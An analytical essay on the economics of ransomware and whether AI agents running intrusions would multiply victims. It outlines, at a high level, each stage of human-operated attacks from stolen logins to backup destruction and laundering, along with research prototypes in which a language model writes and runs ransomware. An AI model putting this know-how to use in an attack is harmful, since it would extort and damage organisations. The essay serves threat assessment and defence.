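# AI agents in place of ransomware operators: would victims and damages multiply?

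## How a ransomware attack is run by hand

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts the files on a computer so that their owner can no longer read them. The criminals behind it then demand payment for the key, almost always in cryptocurrency. The first examples date from the late 1980s, but the business became viable only in 2013, with a program called CryptoLocker. According to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, CryptoLocker combined public-key encryption that victims could not break with cryptocurrency payment, which let the gang collect the ransom.

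Ransomware of that period mostly locked one device at a time, and the criminals didn't need to know whose device it was. WannaCry was the extreme case. In May 2017 it spread by itself from machine to machine through a flaw in Windows file sharing, hitting Britain's National Health Service among many others. Marion's *Ransomware* (2025), a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the damage at around $4 billion. WannaCry and NotPetya, another self-spreading attack that year, were useless as extortion because victims who paid could not get a working key. But both showed how much more harm follows when a large organisation's network stops. In 2018 the two British agencies saw criminals turning towards larger organisations, a practice known as "big game hunting".

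By March 2020, Microsoft was contrasting "hands-on-keyboard" attacks with self-spreading malware such as WannaCry and NotPetya. It coined the term "human-operated ransomware" for these attacks, in which people direct the intrusion step by step inside the victim's network.

Ransoms rose because a person inside a network can do things that a worm cannot. An operator (the person who carries out the intrusion by hand once the group has access) can look for an administrator's account, find the backups, copy sensitive files and then encrypt the systems that the business depends on. The group can then demand payment both to restore the systems and to keep the files private, which is known as double extortion. How far ransoms rose is less certain. Marion cites a survey by the security firm Sophos with a median payment of $2 million in 2024, and an independent study with a median of $1,176. The two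 almost certainly cover different kinds of victim.

Criminals already had a method, the worm, that needed almost no labour per victim. The most damaging groups nevertheless moved to one that needs skilled people, apparently because they earned more by judging how to handle each victim than by reaching more victims. AI agents matter because they could supply some of that judgement at a cost per victim closer to the worm's.

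### Who does the work and who gets the money

The most common arrangement is ransomware-as-a-service, in which a core group supplies affiliates with software, payment pages and a brand. Affiliates are criminal contractors who use the group's software to run attacks in return for a share of the ransom. The core group usually also runs a leak site, where it names victims and publishes stolen data to press them to pay. When newspapers report that "LockBit" attacked a company, LockBit typically provided the software and the brand, and an unidentified affiliate broke in.

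Marion puts the affiliate's usual share at about 70%. The NCSC and NCA wrote in 2023 that the core group's cut had until recently been about 45% and was falling as more groups competed. They said affiliates get the larger share because they are more skilled and do more of the work.

Some ransomware groups are organised differently. The group behind Conti, one of the largest until it closed in 2022, kept most of the attack in-house. Most of its operators earned a salary plus commission, and the core kept most of the profit. *Organised Cybercrime*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the group's salaried staff at between 65 and 100 at one point. Some small gangs buy ransomware code or use leaked code, and do everything else themselves. They seldom extract large ransoms from big companies.

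The initial access broker comes before all of these. This criminal breaks into networks or collects logins and sells the access to others. One such broker, Aleksei Volkov, received a prison sentence in March 2026. ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* reports that he charged up to $1,000 for access to a business network, plus a percentage of the profits. Two of his victims paid about $1.5 million between them, and he received more than $256,000 of that, or roughly 17%, which was far more than his fee for access.

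Some groups also use specialist negotiators, on their own staff or from outside, and nearly all depend on people who turn cryptocurrency into spendable money.

### One attack, from access to laundering

Much of the recent detail on how these attacks run comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ransomware cases Mandiant handled in 2025. The sample covers only organisations that called Mandiant in, and it leaves out data-only extortion, in which criminals demand payment to keep stolen data private without encrypting anything. But the paper is unusually specific about what the attackers did by hand.

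**Access.** Most attacks start without a chosen victim. Criminals scan the internet for devices with known flaws, try common passwords on login pages, or pay, typically less than $100, for passwords that malware has stolen from people's browsers. Software does nearly all of this. In a third of Mandiant's cases, attackers got in through a confirmed or suspected software flaw, most often in the firewalls and remote-access products at the edge of a company's network.

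Filtering the logins is the first step that requires judgement. A broker checks that a login works and belongs to a business, estimates how many machines it could reach, identifies the network's owner and looks up the company's value in commercial databases. Good logins sell for thousands of dollars.

*M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review (Kutscher, 2026), reports that the median time between first access and hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This happened because access partners increasingly install the second group's malware themselves during the first infection. The figure therefore measures the time until the malware arrives, not the time until an operator starts work. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025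 investigations of all kinds, up from 4% in 2022.

After the handover, there may be a long wait before the attack. In a 2022 survey of the criminal economy, Microsoft described groups that hold access to thousands of potential targets and work through them "as their staffing allows", over several months, in order of the ransom they expect. Some accesses never lead to an attack. In other cases, it takes less than an hour to get from first access to ransom. These calendar times reveal little about operator hours per intrusion, the human working time needed to take one access through to an extortion demand.

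**Exploration.** The operator, usually the affiliate or someone working for the affiliate, has to learn what kind of network this is, and scripts help a good deal. In about half of Mandiant's cases the attackers ran off-the-shelf network scanners, and some used a single script to collect account and system details. Microsoft found that many access campaigns gather basic information automatically in the first few minutes. A person then reads the output and picks out what matters, such as which accounts have wide powers, which security products are running and whether the network looks well defended.

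Lateral movement means going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, to reach an account with authority over all of them. In roughly 85% of the cases, the attackers used Remote Desktop, the ordinary Windows feature that shows one machine's screen on another, with accounts they had stolen or created. This work involves looking at a screen and noticing useful details. In one case, the attackers probably found a readable password on a firewall appliance, and an administrator's account used the same password, which gave them control of the whole network.

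Fixed scripts are weakest at this stage, because networks differ and defences interrupt the attack. Microsoft observed that when antivirus software blocks a tool, the attackers switch to another, alter the blocked one or tamper with the antivirus. Blocking one technique may therefore leave the intruder in the network, with more knowledge of its defences.

**Theft of data.** Sadayappan and colleagues found confirmed or suspected data theft in 77% of the 2025 intrusions, up from 57% a year earlier. The copying is mechanical, and attackers mostly do it with the same synchronisation tools that companies use for legitimate transfers. One intruder had the tool send every file of the types on a list. Choosing valuable files takes more attention. Intruders went after legal, personnel and accounting files, opened emails and tried to browse shared document sites. In one intrusion the search terms included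 "passport" and "cyber insurance". The intruder plausibly searched for the second because a victim's policy would help the attackers judge how much to ask for.

**Backups and defences.** Attackers try to make backups unusable before encrypting anything, because a victim that can restore its systems has less reason to pay. Many ransomware programs delete local backups automatically. Separate backup systems have to be attacked individually, and operators often do this by hand. In one case they overwrote the system software on a nine-machine backup cluster, which made the data inaccessible. Kutscher regards this deliberate destruction of victims' ability to recover as a systemic shift in 2025.

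**Encryption** is the most automated step. The software locks the files with a fast symmetric key (one key both locks and unlocks), locks that key with a public key made for the victim, and locks the matching private key with the criminals' own public key. Only the holder of the criminals' private key can undo these locks. Operators spread the program with the victim's own administration tools, and in one incident they tried to encrypt more than 500 machines. Deployment is still often manual on virtualisation servers, although Mandiant saw some attackers scripting parts of it in 2025. Each of these servers runs many virtual computers, so locking one server takes them all down. Attackers targeted such infrastructure in about 43% of the cases.

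**Demand and negotiation.** The victim finds a note that leads to a chat page, usually provided by the core group, where the criminals negotiate the ransom. Talks with a large company can take a long time, and the price changes with what the criminals believe the victim can afford. They may also apply pressure outside the chat. CyberScoop reported that victims of the Yanluowang group, one of Volkov's customers, described harassing phone calls and floods of traffic to their systems. The criminals also have to decide which threat will hurt the victim. NCSC and NCA describe groups that encrypt the systems of logistics firms, which cannot run without them, and rely on data-only extortion against healthcare providers, for whom patients' privacy matters most.

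**Laundering.** If the victim pays, the criminals have to make the money spendable. Mixing services split the payment into smaller transactions and pass it through several exchanges to make it harder to trace, and some exchanges knowingly help. One mixer, ChipMixer, laundered $3 billion in cryptocurrency, from ransomware and other sources, between 2017 and 2023, when police seized it. The criminals buy most of this work as a service, and the operator takes no part in it.

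### Where AI could enter

Software already does most of the scanning at the start of an intrusion and most of the encrypting at the end. People still do much of the work in between, from first exploring the network to destroying the backups, and they also handle the negotiation. These are the tasks for which an AI agent might matter. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses actions, reads the results and continues towards a goal. A script also runs without a person, but its author fixed its steps in advance, so it cannot adapt when the network differs from what the author expected.

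News reports use "AI attack" for several quite different things. For the security firm Bitdefender, Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026), sorts them into three:

- In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware, often in large quantities.
- In an AI-assisted attack, human engineers build the tools and use AI to get through the work faster.
- In an AI-operated attack, AI conducts the intrusion: it picks and writes the commands, reads what comes back and adjusts.

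The last of these uses what Baciu calls an agentic loop, a program that passes each result to a model and runs whatever the model returns. Real cases can fit more than one category, and Baciu thinks the intrusion in the title was run partly by a human and partly by a loop.

The three differ greatly in their effect on the supply of labour. Ransomware code was cheap before language models could write any, so having a model write more of it saves little money. NCSC and NCA note that the source code of one well-known family went on sale for as little as $2,000, and that the code of LockBit 3.0 and Conti leaked and is available to any criminal. AI assistance may shorten some of an operator's tasks, but an operator is still needed. Only AI-operated attacks could remove most of the operator hours, and they had no visible effect in Mandiant's casework by the end of 2025. Kutscher did not regard 2025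 as a year in which breaches came directly from AI, and attributed most successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures.

### Four questions

Whether agents would multiply victims and damages depends on four questions, and we can infer very little about the others from a confident answer to one.

1. **Is labour the scarce input?** Microsoft's remark about staffing suggests that some groups hold more accesses than their people can work. Other groups may be short of good accesses, or of victims willing to pay, and extra hands would do little for them.
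2. **Can agents supply it?** An agent would have to do more than run commands correctly. It would have to recover from failures in a network that it has never seen, without giving itself away, and cost less than the person it replaces.
3. **Would the extra intrusions pay?** Groups that rank their accesses by expected ransom have already taken the best ones, so agents would be working on what people passed over. NCSC and NCA call the conversion rate from victim to payment "quite low", and Sadayappan and colleagues see signs that ransomware is becoming less profitable overall.
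4. **Would damages rise in step?** Ransoms and losses can come far apart. Volkov's victims paid about $1.5 million but suffered more than $9 million in actual losses, since a business that refuses to pay still has to rebuild. Extra attacks could therefore do a great deal of harm while earning their authors very little. If the added victims were mostly small organisations, on the other hand, total damages would probably grow more slowly than the number of victims.

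## The economic argument that operators limit the number of victims

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet, many without basic security precautions, but only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that most people escape attacks that take individual effort because attacking them isn't worth it. He was writing about ordinary internet users, not companies with ransomware in their networks, but his reasoning is the best basis for the claim that operators' time limits the number of victims.

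### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

Herley treats the attacker as a business. Suppose the attacker goes after N people, a share Y of them fall for it, and each of those yields V on average. Then:

- revenue = N × Y × V
- profit = revenue − C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people

The argument depends on how the cost C grows with the number of targets. In a scalable attack such as spam, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. In a non-scalable attack, each target takes effort, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

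An attacker who works on each target individually can reach far fewer people than a spammer can for the same money. Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, and assumes it broke even, so it also cost $2,800. For that amount, an attacker who spent one hour on each target, at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

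The targeted attacker has to make up for this with a higher success rate or richer victims. A higher success rate alone isn't enough. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones 72%, which is 4.5 times as many but far short of 900,000 times. So the targeted attacker needs victims worth far more than the average, and can find them only if value is concentrated in a few targets and visible from outside. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker with limited hours would waste them on nearly everybody else.

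A spammer can't afford to personalise messages as a targeted attacker does. Herley estimates that personalising the messages in that campaign would have paid only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each, so a scalable attack has to be entirely automated.

Human-operated ransomware is a mixture of the two. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley describes the same mixture in the "Nigerian prince" fraud, which starts as a mass mailing and becomes slow manipulation of the few who reply. In ransomware, the cheap mass stage is the search for access, and the slow stage is the operator's work. Herley's two conditions also seem to hold, since some companies can pay far more than others and anyone can look up their revenue. His theory therefore predicts roughly the ranking of accesses that Microsoft saw. Organisations low in that ranking are safe partly because criminal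 labour is expensive.

If labour became cheap, criminals could also be less selective about their targets. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would succeed and make a profit. If one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, he has to find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest, which is very hard. If attacks became ten times cheaper (this step isn't in Herley), one success in 200 would be enough, and the feature would need to be only 50 times more common. The attacker could then profitably attack many targets that were previously too unlikely to pay off.

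### The claim that language models remove the limit

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues update this argument in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025). They say criminals have had to choose between depth (a lot of effort on one valuable target) and breadth (a crude attack on millions), and that language models could allow both at once. They also argue that unreliable models are less of a problem for criminals than for most users. If 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the criminal loses about 10% of the value. They thought the attacks they demonstrated were probably still too expensive to be profitable in 2025, but expected that to change because, by their account, the price of a given level of model performance had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold in three years.

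This argument needs two adjustments before it applies to human-operated ransomware. Carlini and colleagues' example of a crude, generic attack is the older, one-device kind of ransomware, which locks every file and makes everyone the same demand. Criminals who attack companies already pay for individual attention to each victim, so an agent would replace an existing cost, which if anything makes the argument more direct. The point about failures is weaker here, because a failed intrusion into a company can alert its defenders and use up access that the group paid for.

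Two other publications make the same claim more briefly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says in general terms that full automation "would remove the bottleneck of human involvement". *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) applies the claim to the work after the break-in, where an agent could study the victim's systems, find what is valuable and adapt its actions at little extra cost per victim.

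The most specific economic claims about ransomware come from *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025). Raz and colleagues, engineers at New York University, built a prototype that runs on a victim's computer and has a language model write its code during the attack. The program surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, chooses whether to encrypt, steal or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that fits the victim. One run uses about 23,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge), which Raz and colleagues price at about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 rates.

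They conclude from this that an autonomous pipeline "eliminates skilled manpower bottlenecks" and makes it worth extorting smaller victims that gangs once considered unprofitable. One such program could carry out thousands of personalised attacks. They say the cost could fall to zero with small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### What the 70 cents leaves out

Raz and colleagues assume that the attacker is already on the machine. Their threat model excludes gaining higher privileges, evading security software and moving to other machines, and it doesn't cover negotiation or payment. The test machines each held between 200 and 500 files, and the tests didn't require finding an administrator's account or destroying a backup cluster.

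Those omissions include most of what operators do by hand. The $0.70 covers surveying one computer, choosing files, encrypting or copying them, and writing a note, much of which ordinary software already did for almost nothing. Raz and colleagues compare this cost with the staffing and infrastructure costs of a traditional ransomware operation, which does a much bigger job. They also leave out the costs of access and laundering. "Zero" is too low even for the computing, since someone has to pay for the hardware (they used a server with two data-centre graphics cards).

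The price per run also leaves out the cost of failures. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, argues that any large-scale attack has to be profitable on average, not just in particular cases. The relevant figure is therefore the cost per ransom received, and the price per run is only a small part of it.

*Mako* (2026), a paper on an agent that breaks into web applications, gives some idea of how much more a realistic intrusion would cost. The agent's campaign against 104 test targets used an estimated 1.03 billion tokens, or about 10 million per target, which is more than 400 times the figure for a Ransomware 3.0 run. But the whole campaign cost $479 at list prices, or $4.61 per target, because the agent relied mainly on a cheap model and about 95% of the tokens were input.

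A web test target is much simpler than a company network, so suppose that a full intrusion costs a thousand times Raz and colleagues' figure, or $700. If the agent replaced 80 hours of an operator's work, the group would be paying less than $9 an hour for skilled labour. At that rate, I think the weak point of the argument is whether an agent can do the work that the prototype skips, not the price of computing.

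### A model with three limits

Even a capable agent helps a group only if the group is short of labour. A simple model shows when that is so. Three things can limit the number of attacks that a group completes in a month: its usable accesses, its operator hours divided by the hours each intrusion takes, and the number of negotiations it can handle. The scarcest of them sets the total. In symbols, with some attempts failing:

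- attempts = the smaller of (accesses) and (operator hours ÷ operator hours per intrusion)
- completed attacks = the smaller of (attempts × share that succeed) and (negotiation capacity)

This example uses invented numbers to show how the limits interact. Each month, a group has 300 usable accesses, 1,600 operator hours (about ten full-time people) and capacity for 40 negotiations. Each intrusion takes 80 hours and, for simplicity, always succeeds. The operators can therefore carry out 1,600 ÷ 80 = 20 attacks a month. Their labour is the limit, because 280 accesses and half the negotiating capacity go unused.

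Now agents do most of the work, and each intrusion takes only 8 hours of a person's time. The same staff can attempt 200 intrusions, but agents are clumsier than people, so only 100 succeed. The group can negotiate with only 40 of those victims. Cutting the labour per intrusion tenfold has therefore doubled the number of completed attacks, from 20 to 40, and the group reaches 100 only if it also automates negotiation.

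Once an intrusion takes less than about 5.3 hours, the staff can attempt all 300 accesses, so saving more labour doesn't increase the number of attacks. Half the attempts fail, which limits the group to 150 attacks unless it gets more accesses or agents that fail less often.

An attack that still takes 8 hours of human time per victim is non-scalable in Herley's sense, because twice as many victims take twice as many hours. The group can attack more of the targets on its list, but it still has to choose among them. The attack begins to scale like spam only when the human time per victim falls close to zero.

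### Who the extra victims are

The effect on revenue and damages depends on who the additional victims are. Continuing the invented example, suppose an attack costs each original victim $1 million on average, and 25% of them pay a ransom of $300,000. For smaller victims, an attack costs $300,000, and 15% pay a ransom of $60,000. Negotiation is now automatic, so the group completes all 100 attacks.

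| Invented scenario | Victims | Victims who pay | Revenue | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacks, run by hand | 20 | 5 | $1.5m | $20m |
| 100 victims like the old ones | 100 | 25 | $7.5m | $100m |
| 100 small victims | 100 | 15 | $0.9m | $30m |
| 20 like the old ones and 80 small | 100 | 17 | $2.2m | $44m |

Victims multiply by five in all three automated cases, but damages do so only if the new victims resemble the old ones. With 100 small victims, the group earns 40% less while doing 50% more damage. No sensible group would give up its good targets for that, so the last row probably better reflects what happens when access to good targets runs out. In that row, revenue rises by about half and damages slightly more than double.

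In this example, small victims are "too small to be profitable" only in comparison with large ones. A small victim is worth $9,000 on average (15% of $60,000), and a large one $75,000. Eighty hours of work on the small victim would still bring in more than $110 an hour, but operators pass it over because the same hours spent on a large victim bring in over eight times as much. Likewise, while the group has only 40 negotiation slots, it will give them to the largest victims it can find, so small organisations remain fairly safe until negotiation also takes little work.

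The experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) mostly doubted that better attackers could extract more from each small victim. They were considering companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million, and agreed strongly that ransoms depend more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's sophistication. If they are right, agents would raise ransom revenue mainly by adding victims. Carlini and colleagues are more worried because they expect models to find the particular secret that a victim would pay most to protect. If that happens, the small-victim row of the table is too low.

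### The next shortage

Herley's later article describes an earlier case in which one shortage replaced another. Stealing bank passwords became easy to automate, but banks can reverse most transfers when they discover fraud. Thieves therefore needed "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule could be used only once or twice, so recruiting mules became the limiting factor, and stolen passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

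Ransomware largely avoids that problem, since victims pay in cryptocurrency and the transfer is hard to reverse, but other steps may limit the number of victims. In 2023 the Cl0p group exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and compromised the data of more than a thousand victims at once. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* reports indications that the group had trouble managing so many. Cl0p had in effect removed the limit on intrusions without any AI, but seems to have then been limited by how many victims it could handle after the intrusions.

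Automation also takes work to run. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals use generative AI, notes that automation tools look easy to deploy but become complex to manage at scale, especially where companies are taking effective countermeasures. Someone has to notice when agents stop working and find out why. Supervision might therefore take up part of the 72 hours saved per intrusion in the example.

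None of this protects victims permanently. A new shortage gives criminals a reason to automate the next task, and language models may well be better at negotiating by text than at moving through a network. But under the economic model, it does not follow that there will be ten times as many victims if agents do the work ten times faster.

### Competition for the same victims

The worked example follows one group, and its result can't simply be multiplied by the number of groups, because if every group has agents, they all want the same accesses. Herley has said in a talk that attackers "collide" when they independently go after the same victims, reducing each other's returns. His 2010 paper makes the related point that mass production turns stolen goods into commodities and drives down their price.

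Ransomware groups using agents would first compete for the most attractive victims, because agents don't increase the number of large companies with poor security and good insurance. Groups would also start bidding for decent network access that they used to leave untouched, and much of the gain might go to initial access brokers through higher prices. Those prices would draw more people into breaking into networks, so the supply of access would probably grow, though no one knows by how much.

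There are signs of this kind of crowding in romance fraud. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found some romance scammers complaining that AI chatbots were outcompeting them for victims, in a market where the supply of victims was shrinking anyway. Romance fraud differs from ransomware in many ways, but automation there seems partly to have moved income from one set of criminals to another.

Competition between ransomware groups limits their profits more reliably than it limits harm to victims. If two groups attack the same company, they may earn less in total than one group would have, and the company may have to recover twice.

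### How defenders might respond

Herley points out that scalable attacks are conspicuous, because an attack that reaches millions of people alerts defenders and rival criminals. A group that attacks 100 companies a month leaves more evidence than one that attacks 20. If its agents behave alike, what investigators learn from one victim can protect the others. But the agents may not behave alike. Raz and colleagues' prototype wrote different code on every run, which makes it harder to recognise by its code alone.

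*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) also gives a mathematical reason for some optimism. It finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can compensate for exponential increases in the number of independent attacks. Suppose, as a simplified case, that an attacker has to get past several defences, each of which independently stops nine attempts in ten. Adding one more such defence cancels a tenfold increase in attempts, and adding two cancels a hundredfold increase.

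But defences are not always independent. In the Mandiant case where a firewall and an administrator's account shared a password, finding that password defeated both. Somebody also has to install the extra defence at each potential victim, and the small organisations that agents would newly make worth attacking often have nobody to do it.

Cheap labour would also weaken some defences that work by wasting criminals' time. Herley suggests creating phantom targets, such as fake bank accounts, that look promising and yield nothing. A decoy that wastes 80 hours of an operator's time is a serious deterrent, but it would lose that effect if an agent could do the same work for a few dollars of computing. It may still reveal that an intruder is present. Defenders would do better to force a human back into the attack at some point, because, as Herley notes, an attack is not scalable if any of its costs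 rise in step with the number of victims.

### Whether victims would still trust the criminals

A victim who pays for a decryption key is trusting a criminal to provide one that works. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models how this trust affects the criminal's business. A victim values her files at v and believes there is a probability β of getting them back after paying. She pays only if the ransom is less than β × v. Returning the files takes work, because someone has to match the payment to the victim, send the key and help her use it. The criminal meets a new victim in each period, and later victims learn what happened to earlier ones.

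If victims judge a criminal on his own record, returning the files is nearly always more profitable for him. Cartwright and Cartwright give an example in which returning the files costs 1% of the highest value that any victim puts on them, and a single failure to return them ends all future payments. The criminal should return the files unless he values income from the next victim at less than about 2% of income today. But if there are many kinds of ransomware and victims can't tell them apart, one criminal's behaviour barely affects β, so his best choice is to take the money and return nothing. Every other criminal has the same incentive, so trust falls and payments eventually stop. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which rational victims don't pay when there is no working reputation system.

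Agents could push the business towards that outcome even if nobody intends to cheat. They would let in newcomers with little skill. If an agent damages files or loses a key, the victim is no better off than if the operator had cheated. In Raz and colleagues' tests, the smaller model usually made mistakes in the encryption code, and they warn that such mistakes can occasionally make files unrecoverable. Helping victims to decrypt also takes labour, and a group with 100 victims may not have enough people to do it.

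In the simple version of Cartwright and Cartwright's model, the best ransom to demand is proportional to β, so halving trust halves the criminals' revenue. In the invented example, revenue from 100 large victims would fall from $7.5 million to about $3.8 million, still well above the original $1.5 million. But revenue in the mixed case would fall from $2.2 million to $1.1 million, less than the criminals made before they had agents. No single newcomer has much reason to care about this loss, because most of it falls on other groups.

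Established groups can get around this by protecting a recognisable brand and having agents deploy tested encryption software instead of writing their own. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* finds that reputation is critical where criminals depend on ransoms for access to files, but less so where they can sell the data they stole. The need for trust therefore limits careless encryption more than it limits data theft.

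This limit also takes effect slowly, because victims need time to learn that paying doesn't work. In Cartwright and Cartwright's simulations, a criminal who never returns files does well at first for that reason. Meanwhile, the attacks continue, and victims who pay for a useless key lose the ransom on top of the cost of rebuilding.

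## What ransomware groups' own records show about staffing

The worked example gave its invented group 300 usable accesses a month and enough staff for 20 attacks. Real groups don't publish such figures, but since 2022 hackers, anonymous leakers and the police have exposed the internal records of several. The records are partial, and a single number in them often has several possible explanations, but they are the most direct evidence on whether groups run out of people before they run out of networks to attack.

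### A spreadsheet of break-ins

SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, found the most useful of these records in 2026 while investigating FortiBleed. This campaign aimed to steal logins from more than 430,000 FortiGate firewalls, which control traffic between a company's network and the internet. The criminals had left some of their own servers open. On one of them, SOCRadar saw that an operator using the name TOXMAN had logged in to the negotiation pages of two ransomware groups, INC and Lynx. It also recovered the spreadsheet in which affiliates of both groups tracked their targets, noting which login worked, who was handling the target, roughly how much the company earned and whether anyone had deployed ransomware.

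Four totals in SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked* give a conversion rate for each stage:

| Stage | Targets | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall login pages scanned | about 11,250 | |
| Administrator access to the firewall | 409 | 3.6% |
| Full control of the network | 354 | 87% |
| Encrypted | 12 | 3.4% |

About one login page in 940 led to an encrypted organisation. The first big drop wasted little of the team's effort, because software can test thousands of logins. The last drop matters more here. On these figures, the team fully controlled about 30 networks for each one it encrypted.

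The figure of 354, however, may count firewalls that two of the team's members could administer, rather than networks that the team fully controlled. SOCRadar lists the number of administrator accesses beside each member's name, and the entries for the two most successful members, 111 and 243, add up to exactly 354. (All the entries total 457, or 409 without a member called MONA.) The 87% success rate is also hard to reconcile with the record of the team's exploit specialist, who tried to take over six networks and succeeded with one, although the specialist may have been given the difficult cases.

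The last stage can also be measured against the targets the affiliates labeled "golden", their best ones. These had working remote access, a known route to the accounts that control the network, and enough revenue to be worth attacking. The members' golden entries total 211, though some targets may be counted twice. Twelve encryptions would be about one in 18 of those. On either count, the team left most of its promising targets unencrypted.

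### Who did the work

SOCRadar identified more than 20 people. Three of them, SCROOGE, SHARK and MET, made about 90% of the login checks in its table. SCROOGE, who led the team, made 4,937. MET made far fewer but obtained the most administrator accesses and prepared 75 golden targets. Several specialists looked after servers, scripts and exploits. TOXMAN carried out intrusions, negotiated ransoms and built tools, with heavy use of AI. About ten more people were juniors or support staff with no recorded activity.

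The table attributes all 12 encryptions to one person, TRU02, who obtained only three administrator accesses and so presumably worked mostly on networks others had opened. The attacks seem to have been small. TRU02's entry lists more than 50 PCs and six storage devices, or about four PCs per victim, although SOCRadar (2026) refers in a blog post to hundreds of encrypted machines.

If only TRU02 was able or allowed to encrypt, the shortage was of one particular kind of worker. That would be surprising, since encryption is the most automated step of an attack and a competent colleague could presumably learn it. The spreadsheet may instead record TRU02's encryptions more carefully than everyone else's.

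Even the automated parts of the campaign seem to have needed people. The tool that captured logins usually ran between 07:00 and 18:00 Moscow time. SOCRadar thinks the operators chose these hours partly to blend in with victims' business hours and partly because someone had to be available to deal with the results.

### Whether more operators would have meant more victims

A shortage of operators would explain the backlog of open networks, but the numbers don't fit the simplest version of that explanation. According to SecurityWeek's *FortiBleed Campaign Linked to INC, Lynx Ransomware Attacks*, the campaign had been running since at least February. Twenty people working full-time from February to June would work about 16,000 hours, enough for 200 attacks at the 80 hours per intrusion assumed in the worked example. Even if only five of them were hands-on operators, those five would still have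 had time for 50.

So either an intrusion takes much longer than 80 hours, or the team spent most of its time finding and sorting accesses, or something else kept the number low. If the team controlled 354 networks, it had already done much of the skilled work on each, and a lack of skilled people would be a strange reason to stop there.

Part of the gap is unfinished work. Two members alone had 27 targets marked as in progress, more than twice the 12 that had been encrypted, and the affiliates had a separate label for targets ready to be worked on. All of these count as failures in a snapshot of the records. But even if all 27 ended in encryption, the total would be only 39.

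The affiliates also rejected some targets as "not interesting", often schools, social organisations and hospitals, and ranked countries by priority. Many of the firewalls they got into were in Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region, mostly outside their 13 top-priority countries. Some rejections probably had nothing to do with labour, since a school may have no money and an attack on a hospital attracts the police. In others, the affiliates may have passed over profitable victims because their hours were limited, as Herley's theory predicts. Only those victims would be in more danger if labour became cheap, and they can't be identified from the label alone.

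Companies whose networks were not encrypted may still have been harmed. The label "LOCK" means only that ransomware was deployed, so a company that faced extortion only over stolen data would not have it. Five victims appeared on a separate server that held INC's ransomware and stolen data, and three of them were also in the FortiBleed files. The team may also have sold access to other networks. SOCRadar had originally identified the person behind FortiBleed as an initial access broker, and the spreadsheet's "handed off" label covers only transfers to another operator.

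Some accesses stopped working, and the affiliates had labels for changed passwords and for firewalls that had gone offline. Researchers made the campaign public in mid-June, which probably led more companies to change their logins. A shortage of operators would make these losses worse, because an access left unused for three months is more likely to stop working than one used right away.

It is also unclear how much of the operation SOCRadar saw. INC ranked fifth among all ransomware groups by number of victims in 2026, so the 12 encryptions can be only a small part of what the two groups did. SecurityWeek repeats SOCRadar's figures without independent evidence, and SOCRadar sells security services, including to companies worried about this kind of campaign. SOCRadar's breakdown by industry also refers to more than 700 victims, which doesn't fit with its total of 409 administrator accesses.

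The spreadsheet is good evidence that one team had far more openings than it used for encryption, but much weaker evidence that extra operators would have used the rest. SOCRadar published the labels but not the number of targets under each, or how long they had been there. The labour explanation would look strong if most of the unused targets had been "ready for work" for months, and weak if most were "not interesting" or had changed their passwords.

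### A group with too much access and too little

The Gentlemen, a ransomware-as-a-service group that emerged in mid-2025, had an even larger apparent surplus. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* reports that the group held about 14,700 already compromised FortiGate devices and 969 tested logins. By May 2026 its leak site listed 412 victims, or one for about every 36 compromised devices. However, the group will have reached some listed victims through other kinds of access, and some unlisted victims will have paid before it could list them.

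In the same month, an anonymous seller released part of the group's internal chats. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) identifies nine active accounts. It also uses samples of the ransomware to link 29 attacks to eight affiliates. One affiliate carried out ten of these attacks, and the group's administrator carried out four. Check Point Research thinks there are almost certainly more affiliates, but a few people seem to carry out a large share of the attacks.

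These chats allow a very rough estimate of the labour behind each attack. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) confirmed 66 victims in messages covering about six months. If nine people worked full-time throughout, that comes to about 130 hours per victim, including time spent on failures, tools and administration. The estimate would be lower if some people worked part-time or the missing chats contain more victims, and higher if people outside the chats helped. Still, it suggests that the 80 hours in the worked example is the right order of magnitude.

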